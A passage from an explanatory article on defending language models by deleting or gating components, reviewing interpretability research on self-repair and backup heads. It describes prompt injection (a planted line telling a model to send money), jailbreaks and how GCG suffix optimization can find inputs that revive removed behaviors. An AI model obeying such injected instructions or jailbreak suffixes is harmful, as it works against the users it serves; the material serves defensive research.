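# Removing parts of a language model as a defense against attackers who choose the inputs

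## What is removed from the model, and what can the attacker still do?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, in which many small parts each add to a shared calculation. A component-removal defense deletes, silences or scales down some of those parts so that an unwanted behavior fails. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), a study that deleted neurons to make models lose a chosen skill, presents the hypothesis behind this defense, which is that removing parts seems more likely to eradicate a behavior than to cover it up. However, models often keep working after a removal because other parts take over, so an attacker who chooses the input may be able to find text that brings the behavior back through the remaining parts.

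Researchers have aimed such defenses at three behaviors. One is following injected instructions. Suppose a user asks a model to count the letter R on a web page, and a stranger has planted a line on that page telling the model to send money. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this example. The planted line is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model should treat as data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

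Another target is compliance with harmful requests. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse to write insulting limericks about coworkers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to write one anyway, such as the same request with odd-looking text attached.

The last is recall of dangerous knowledge, which a harmless fact can illustrate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model completes statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with the word "baseball". Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. A defender who wanted the model to unlearn this fact would look for the parts that produce "baseball".

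### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that after layer *l* the vector at a given token is

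$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where *a* is the attention part's contribution and *m* the feed-forward part's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes into it stays there until some later layer cancels it, and layers communicate only through it. After the last layer the model converts the sum into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

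The attention part consists of separate heads, whose job is to move information from one token's position to another's. A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the keys *K* of all tokens so far, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values *V*:

$$\text{head output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

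Here *d* is the number of entries in the query vector, and softmax is the function that makes the weights positive and sum to one. Elhage and colleagues point out that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it carries over from them. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120, with 64 in each of its 80 layers.

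Each feed-forward neuron works on one token position at a time. It computes a single number from the residual stream at that position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the reply grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. A defense that alters how the model processes the prompt can therefore still affect the reply through the cached keys and values.

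Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a whole layer, a head or a single neuron. This definition is convenient for a defender because each component is one term in a sum and can be removed. It also shows why removing one may not be enough, since the other terms remain and the later ones depend on the sum.

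### Ablation and its effects

To learn which components carry a behavior, researchers ablate them, which means replacing a component's output while the model runs and watching what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of texts; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes that average from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

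Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that contributes much the same vector whatever the text says would therefore look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Zero ablation also creates an internal state that the model never met in training, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the head's work, as Huang (2026) explains in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. *Thinking Sparks!* accordingly treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely. A defense that deletes heads does remove them completely.

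Even zeroing a single attention head is easy to get wrong. In GPT-2, the outputs of all heads in a layer pass through a shared matrix that mixes them before they reach the residual stream. Zeroing a head-sized slice after the mixing removes part of every head's output, and Huang found this mistake in existing code. When the task was to copy a short word sequence, the faulty and correct methods gave almost unrelated rankings of GPT-2's heads (a correlation of 0.057), with no overlap between their five most important heads.

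When done correctly, ablation identified heads that mattered. Removing one of the top five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. It is much less clear whether those five were specific to copying. Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to an arithmetic task, and the difference was only suggestive at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). This matters to a defender because a head whose removal breaks the unwanted behavior may also be needed for other tasks.

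There is a further choice about what to measure. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the model's output when everything downstream is free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its original value, so that it captures only what the component adds to the output by itself. Writing *Y* for the score of interest, *Z* for the component, *z′* for its replacement value and *M* for all the other components, with *m* their values in the intact model, McGrath and colleagues define

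$$\text{total} = Y(Z = z') - Y, \qquad \text{direct} = Y(Z = z',\, M = m) - Y$$

Whether an ablation measures a head's direct or total effect depends on where the head's output is replaced. *Successor Heads* (2023), which studies heads that step sequences forward (such as Monday to Tuesday), measures the direct effect by replacing the head's output with the ablated one at the end of the model, after all other components have run. Replacing it in place can change what later components compute, so this gives the total effect.

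With the Honus Wagner prompt, a component has a large direct effect if its own output raises the score of "baseball". It has an indirect effect if a later component needs information from that output to raise the score. That information may be only that the text is about Wagner.

The total effect of removing a helpful component is often smaller than its direct effect, even though removal could also break things downstream. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit. If the logit falls by only 0.2 when they ablate the head, later components have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. A defender needs the total effect to be large. The components with the largest direct effects contributed most directly to the answer in the intact model, but the model may still be able to produce it without them.

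### Deleting, scaling and gating

Defenses differ in how much of a component they remove. The simplest method is deletion, which permanently sets the component's output to zero for every input. *Dissecting Language Models* deletes individual neurons. In the model families it tested, OPT and Galactica, deleting feed-forward neurons separated the unwanted skill from the model's other abilities better than deleting attention neurons did.

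Scaling leaves the component running and multiplies its output by a factor. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a defense against jailbreaks, learns which attention heads to scale and by how much. A factor below 1 weakens a head, and one above 1 strengthens it. The factor is always above zero, so no head is fully silenced. The defense recomputes the factor at each token from the head's query vector, so it depends partly on the attacker's text. The scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt, but it affects the reply through the key-value cache.

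The gates that Shilov and colleagues use act earlier, on what a head attends to. Their system labels every token as trusted (the user's request, for example), untrusted (a fetched web page) or part of the chat format. For each head, it learns a gate, a factor between 0 and 1, for every pairing of labels. The gate multiplies the head's attention weights before they are rescaled to sum to one. If a head would have split its attention evenly between a trusted and an untrusted token, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to about 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend to the web page, which the model needs to do to count the R's. The whole defense for Llama-3.3-70B consists of 46,080 learned numbers.

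The labels have to come from outside the model, so such a gate doesn't help when the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak. The harmful request then has the trusted label, and there is no untrusted text to block.

### What the attacker can do

The attackers considered here choose text and cannot change the model. Obidov and colleagues state the usual version of this assumption, in which the defender hosts the model and the attacker may know everything about it, including its weights, but can act on it only through prompts. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and writes the whole request. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls only a document or web page the model will read, and the user is often the victim. People who hold the weights pose a different problem because they can retrain the model to undo a defense.

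Attackers also vary in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect any chosen score. A black-box attacker sees only the replies. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical, and says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The distinction is not strict, because some services return token probabilities along with the text, and inputs found with full access to an openly released model sometimes work on a closed one.

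An attacker with white-box access to the defended model can compute gradients through the components that remain. Those gradients reflect any remaining ways the model can produce the unwanted behavior, so the attacker does not need to know which heads were removed or which have taken over their role.

An optimization-based attack uses such information to search for an input by repeatedly improving a numerical score. The common example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It adds a string of tokens, the suffix, to a request that the model would refuse. The score is the negative log-probability of a chosen opening of the reply, typically a few words of agreement. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference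 in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p\,(y^{*} \mid q \oplus s)$$

where *q* is the request, *s* the suffix, ⊕ means joining the two, and *y\** is the chosen opening. The attack looks for the suffix that makes this number as small as possible. If the model gives the opening a probability of one in a thousand, the score is about 6.9; at one in two it is about 0.7. The opening serves as a proxy. The attacker wants the whole harmful reply, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) gives the reason for aiming at the first words: a model whose reply already begins with agreement often goes on to comply. Nothing in the score refers to heads or neurons.

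Black-box attackers can run searches too. They can try random changes to the input, or train a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it whenever the target's reply shows that an attack worked.

A good score does not guarantee a harmful reply, so researchers judge the replies separately and report an attack success rate. Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran GCG for 150 steps on each of 100 harmful requests, 50 from each of two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and counted the share for which an automated judge scored the reply above 0.5. Against Llama-3-8B the rate was 28% on both collections. They then had the model answer from layer 15 of its 32 through a small trained add-on, which amounts to removing the later layers, and the rate fell to 4% on HarmBench and 2% on AdvBench. The shortened model was also much worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice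 exam, fell from 62% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Llama-2-7B lost less ability under the same treatment, but success on HarmBench fell only from 44% to 36%. When a model has lost much of its general ability along with the unwanted behavior, it is hard to attribute a low success rate to the defense.

The rate also depends on how much computation the attacker can use. In their GCG-style tests, Shilov and colleagues allow up to 10^17 arithmetic operations per target and count the target as broken if any suffix found within that limit works. More computation can therefore raise the rate but never lower it, so two defenses are comparable only at the same limit.

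## What happens inside a model when a component is removed?

Researchers first came across self-repair in 2022, while working out how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model beginnings such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the other name from the logit of the right one. Over 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

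### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the answer backward from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four heads in the middle layers pass this on, which steers later heads away from "John". Three late heads, the name movers, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers fed them many different ones. In more than 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other late heads also attend to the remaining name but lower its score.

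The logit difference fell by only 5% when the researchers ablated all three name mover heads at once, even though the heads had looked indispensable. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average output on sentences with the same grammar and unrelated names.

When they searched again for heads that directly affected the output, they found new ones, and they labeled the eight strongest backup name movers. These heads are easy to overlook beforehand. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed heads one at a time from the intact model, they ranked near the bottom. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

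Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit of 26 heads, which include the backups, was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. These were close when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group, such as the name movers. But a greedy search, which picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So even this detailed circuit left out components that matter after some removals, and testing random heads had not revealed this.

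Changing the input could also make the circuit fail, because it relies on detecting which name occurs twice. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a control where the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead. They add that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

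### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 small is a small model, and the task is narrow. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts like the one about Honus Wagner. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs resampled from 15 other prompts, then measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred next token.

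For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. To find out why, the researchers measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads, though they acknowledge that the recovery is only partial and that sometimes only one layer compensates.

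The output of the late feed-forward layers also changed. In the intact model, these layers often lower the score of the leading answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablation weakened the attention layers' support for that answer, the feed-forward layers lowered its score by less.

The researchers added up the changes in all later layers and found that the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations in the middle layers, where the responses were strongest. The amount restored tracked the amount removed most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Attention layers produced much of the repair after early ablations, but nearly all of the repair after an ablation at layer 23 came from weaker erasure.

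The Hydra effect and weaker erasure look alike at the output but have different implications for a defender. In the Hydra effect, another attention layer adds new support for the answer. Weaker erasure by itself adds no support, so the answer survives only if other components already favored it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used prompts built for the purpose. Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and for single heads. They took Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and ran it on a million tokens of the text collection used to train it. They ablated each head separately by resampling and compared two changes, the change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's own direct effect (DE):

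$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

For the head that contributes 0.5 and whose removal causes a drop of only 0.2, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a helpful head means the ablation also disrupted later computation.

Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda also averaged over just the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair across model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama.

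On average, later components made up for only part of a removed head's contribution, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's score. The researchers plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each and found that the repair varied widely, from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head had contributed on others, where the correct token scored higher without the head. One head in layer 20 often had a considerable direct effect on the score, but that effect had no clear relation to how much removing the head lowered the score.

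This variation matters because a defender cannot infer much about a particular prompt from a good average result. An attacker who can try many prompts needs only a few on which the repair is strong. Rushing and Nanda sampled ordinary text and did not search for such prompts, so their results do not show how strong an attacker could make the repair.

### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repair comes from layer normalization rather than from other heads or neurons. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, this step divides the stream by a factor proportional to its size. Llama uses a close variant. In Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, so only this division follows the heads of the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair when they removed those heads.

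Let *S* be the dividing factor in the intact model and *S′* the factor after the ablation. For a head in the last layer, the change in the right token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the change to everything that remains, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution. The first is usually positive because a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several components are predicting the same token. Removing that output shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining logits larger.

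Suppose the right token has a logit of 12 and its nearest rival a logit of 2. The head contributes 0.5 to the right token and nothing to the rival, and removing it makes *S/S′* equal to 1.02. The right token's logit falls to 1.02 × (12 − 0.5) = 11.73, and the rival's rises to 1.02 × 2 = 2.04. The right token's lead therefore shrinks from 10 to 9.69. Without the change in scale, it would have shrunk to 9.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss.

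How often the remaining logits grow after a head is removed depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M mattered most, they grew on about 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Permanently deleting a head is zero ablation, so a defender who does this should expect some of this growth, though its size differs from head to head.

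Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because some tokens gave such extreme percentages that the researchers capped each one between 0 and 100%. They point out that the average could also mean that rescaling outweighed the head's entire direct effect on about 30% of tokens.

### Components that stop opposing the answer

The erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole feed-forward layers depends heavily on a few neurons at a time. Suppose an early component adds *x* to the correct token's logit, and this triggers a later neuron that subtracts 0.7*x*. Together they add 0.3*x*. Ablating the early component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*.

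Rushing and Nanda measured how later neurons compensate for a missing attention head. They ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final feed-forward layer. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated most had often been lowering the answer's score before the ablation.

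Which neurons made the repair depended on the prompt. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most helpful neurons in Pythia-160M for each of the most strongly repaired tokens, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists. A defender would therefore struggle to prevent the repair by also deleting a small, fixed set of neurons. Rushing and Nanda do not report what share of the total repair comes from this mechanism. They suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons also shift by small amounts that largely cancel out.

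Attention heads can also lower an answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that do this to the right name. Given the text "All's fair in love and", early components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

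On the sentences about Mary and John, the same behavior works against the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the suppressing heads lower its score. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the suppressing heads lower the score less. McDougall and colleagues found that the two suppressing heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed. This figure comes from one task in one small model. It cannot be added to the 30% for rescaling, because that is a share of the head's direct effect.

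### Later heads that take over the job

When the name mover heads copy "Mary", the suppressing heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, so the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and begin to copy it.

Researchers only partly understand what suppresses the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues edited the input to the later heads, removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed, so the signal that suppresses them must be mostly in the rest of the name movers' output. A defender who looks only at which words a head promotes would miss that signal.

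Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. An early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs to be done. The first head that can do the task does it and writes a signal that it is finished. If that head is missing, the first signal is still there and a later head does the task.

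Some direct evidence supports this. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying names. Backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text in an intact model. In GPT-2 Medium, when the researchers added one head's output back into its own input, the head contributed less, as if its job were already done.

Other observations count against the hypothesis. Models do not seem to repair the loss of heads that attend to the preceding token or heads that continue repeated sequences, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" are part of a chain of steps that other layers do not simply duplicate. The hypothesis may therefore hold for only some jobs, and nobody has measured how much self-repair it explains.

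### Does the repair start with the removal?

An ablation compares a model only with and without a component, so it cannot distinguish a later component that switches on after the removal from one that was already opposing the removed component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, addressed this by reducing a signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

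The researchers set these core neurons to a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 they have the values that belong to the opposite answer. At each dose the researchers measured how much a later unit *r*, such as a single neuron, contributed to the correct verdict. They found that a straight line described it well:

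$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term is what the unit contributes regardless of the core neurons, and the slope γ is how strongly it depends on them. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas a unit that only switched on after the loss would stay flat and then rise. In 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, so the unit counteracts the core neurons' signal and does so less as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. They fitted the lines at three doses, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two further doses, depending on the model.

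Ahmad and colleagues also re-examined the heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. Their intervention could reach ten of these heads. Seven of the ten followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair in general occurs when a removal releases an opposition that already exists in the intact model. If they are right, the model's weights already contain the ability to compensate before a defender removes anything.

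The evidence is narrower than the conclusion because it comes mainly from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and from units selected because they promote or suppress words related to truth. The straight line holds only for doses between 1 and −1. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, compared with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda. But Ahmad and colleagues replaced the signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does, so their low figure doesn't show that rescaling is unimportant after a deletion.

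### Why repair appears without dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it does not rely on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. Dropout may encourage self-repair, but self-repair can occur without it.

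McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, and that a model that can tolerate this learns better. None of the later studies described here tests this idea.

Much self-repair may simply be a side effect of mechanisms that would exist even if no component ever failed. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream to control its size. Copy suppression improves ordinary predictions, and McDougall and colleagues found that it makes GPT-2 small less overconfident. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but became more doubtful after finding the effect of rescaling. They also warn that some apparent repair may be an uninteresting result of the unfamiliar internal states that ablation creates.

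*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports related behavior in undamaged models. The researchers ran seven model families on about 100,000 tokens and measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the next layer's, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed the one before it. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear after 21%, so the model learns it.

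The pattern was missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because both designs include dropout, which would discourage this kind of correction. GPT-2 small still has backup heads, so the two phenomena probably have different causes.

When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often began to write in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the early layers. This resembles the Hydra effect, but they caution that it may come from a separate mechanism.

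### Larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-repair on the indirect-object task grows or shrinks as models get larger. They first measured how the mechanisms combine in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. After they ablated the ten strongest name-retrieving heads, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from the remaining heads and feed-forward layers, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression, and about 0.14 from normalization.

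They then compared six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed retrieval heads until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits. They measured how far the correct name's lead fell when the rest of the model could respond freely. They repeated the test with selected backup heads held at their normal output, then again with the copy-suppressing heads held as well.

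| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated for slightly more than the whole loss, so the right name's lead grew. In the three larger models, between 54% and 68% of the loss reached the output.

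Part of the reason is that larger models have less copy suppression to release. The suppressing heads lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. The other attention heads also compensated less, together offsetting about 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9% in the largest.

Large models also have backups. When Gupta and colleagues prevented the selected backup heads in the 12B model from adjusting, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.30 logits. That model had 34 such heads, compared with one in the 1B model. The researchers suggest that with so many heads responding, some changes may cancel others, but they have not tested this. The result is mixed for a defender, because removing heads did more damage in the larger models, but there would also be more compensating heads to find.

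All of this concerns short, templated sentences about two names, and Gupta and colleagues do not know whether it extends to other abilities. These studies ablated individual heads only in models of up to 12 billion parameters, while the defense by Shilov and colleagues gates the heads of a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers have traced what controls backup heads only in GPT-2 small, and have measured single erasing neurons only in models no larger than Llama-7B. None of these studies measures self-repair while a model follows an injected instruction or complies with a harmful request.

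### Recovery from corrupted inputs

A model can also compensate for damage to its input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, without changing the correct answer. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, reading comprehension and commonsense questions. They also trained two small attention-only transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. These transformers saw only undamaged sequences in training, but they could often continue damaged ones correctly.

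Coping with damaged text differs from self-repair because every component still works. The missing information must come from the rest of the text or, in the large models, from what they learned in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting or replacing words lowered it the most, and scrambling the spelling lowered it less.

To locate the recovery, Garg and Beck ran a model on a damaged input, replaced its internal values at chosen positions with those from the undamaged input, and measured how much the right answer's logit changed. In the first layer of the ten-layer number model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. A few layers later, restoring the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost the whole effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The large models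 went through the same two phases but switched at different depths depending on the task.

Training can strengthen this ability. Garg and Beck trained a number model further on moderately damaged sequences. Before this training, accuracy dropped to 50% when they corrupted 40% of a sequence; afterward, they could corrupt 90% before accuracy fell that low, with no measurable loss on undamaged sequences.

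They also combined damaged inputs with ablation in the number model, removing four, six or all eight attention heads from one layer at a time. Averaged over the layers, accuracy stayed close to normal. They infer that recovery relies on information built up in the residual stream rather than on any specialized head. But an average could hide one layer that matters more than the others, and they ran this ablation only in the number model, which has about 4 million parameters.

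## Can the backups be found before the cut is made?

A simple way to decide what to delete is to ablate each component on its own, rank the components by how much damage this causes, and cut from the top of the list. This can miss components that matter only after another one is gone. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small because they had already ablated the name movers.

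### Two components that can replace each other

Suppose that components A and B each have the value 1 when they run and 0 when someone ablates them. A later component adds 1 to the score of an unwanted answer if at least one of them is running. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a formula by which a network can compute this "OR gate":

$$\text{output} = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$$

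Suppose a circuit combines two components, A and B, through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 when both components are running. It stays at 1 if either is ablated alone and falls to 0 only if both are ablated together. Gradients don't reveal the backup either, because a small change to either component leaves the output at 1.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* tested its search algorithm on a toy transformer whose two heads form this gate. The algorithm removes connections one at a time and keeps those the task needs. It dropped the first head because the second could still produce the output, then kept the second because no backup remained. The result correctly describes one way to produce the answer, but a defender who used it as a deletion list would delete only the second head, and the first would keep the output at 1.

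*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares OR gates with AND gates, which need all their inputs, and ADDER gates, in which each input contributes its own share. It shows that fully disabling a circuit requires cutting every input to its OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate. Keeping the circuit working requires only one input to each OR gate, so a search for the smallest working circuit leaves out inputs that a defender has to cut.

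In real models, a backup head and the component it backs up form an imperfect OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablating the original component usually still does visible damage, because the backup repairs only part of it. Ablating only the backup may do no visible damage.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle would still break without either one. If one rock hits first, the other would have broken the bottle a moment later. Backup heads resemble the second case. They are easier to find, because a researcher can ablate the known components and see what takes over. When two components act at once, there may be no known component to start from. Mueller knew of no confirmed example of the first case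 in a large language model, where parallel causes usually add up and each has some measurable effect.

### Damage that does not add up

Gong, Lu and colleagues used zero ablation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* to measure how far GPT-2 small departs from simple addition on the sentences about Mary and John. The intact model's logit difference between the two names was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
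|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven documented name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone. For the same number of random heads, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. But the model did not lose the ability. About half of the logit difference remained, and the model still got 71% of the sentences right.

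In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied small models that reverse or sort sequences and found that ablating a group of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating each one separately.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the damage from removing a set of components is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. If removing A or B alone does no damage but removing both does damage of 1, their interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Testing all pairs would not be enough, because when any one of three components suffices, removing two has no effect. Llama-3.3-70B has about 13 million pairs of heads, and the number of larger groups grows so fast that an exact search is infeasible.

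Because heads interact, a defender cannot assume that deleting more of them always weakens a behavior further. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by about 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact and pushed it toward the wrong name once the circuit was removed.

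### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid the search over groups by starting from components that the analyst already knows. The analyst supplies a primary set *S*, such as the three name movers. For every other component *u*, the method compares the effect of ablating *u* in the intact model with its effect after *S* is gone. If *z* stands for the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever is missing and 0 for the intact model, the two effects are

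$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u \mid S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth from one to the other:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. The function 𝓔 turns the list into a single number, which the researchers then average over the prompts:

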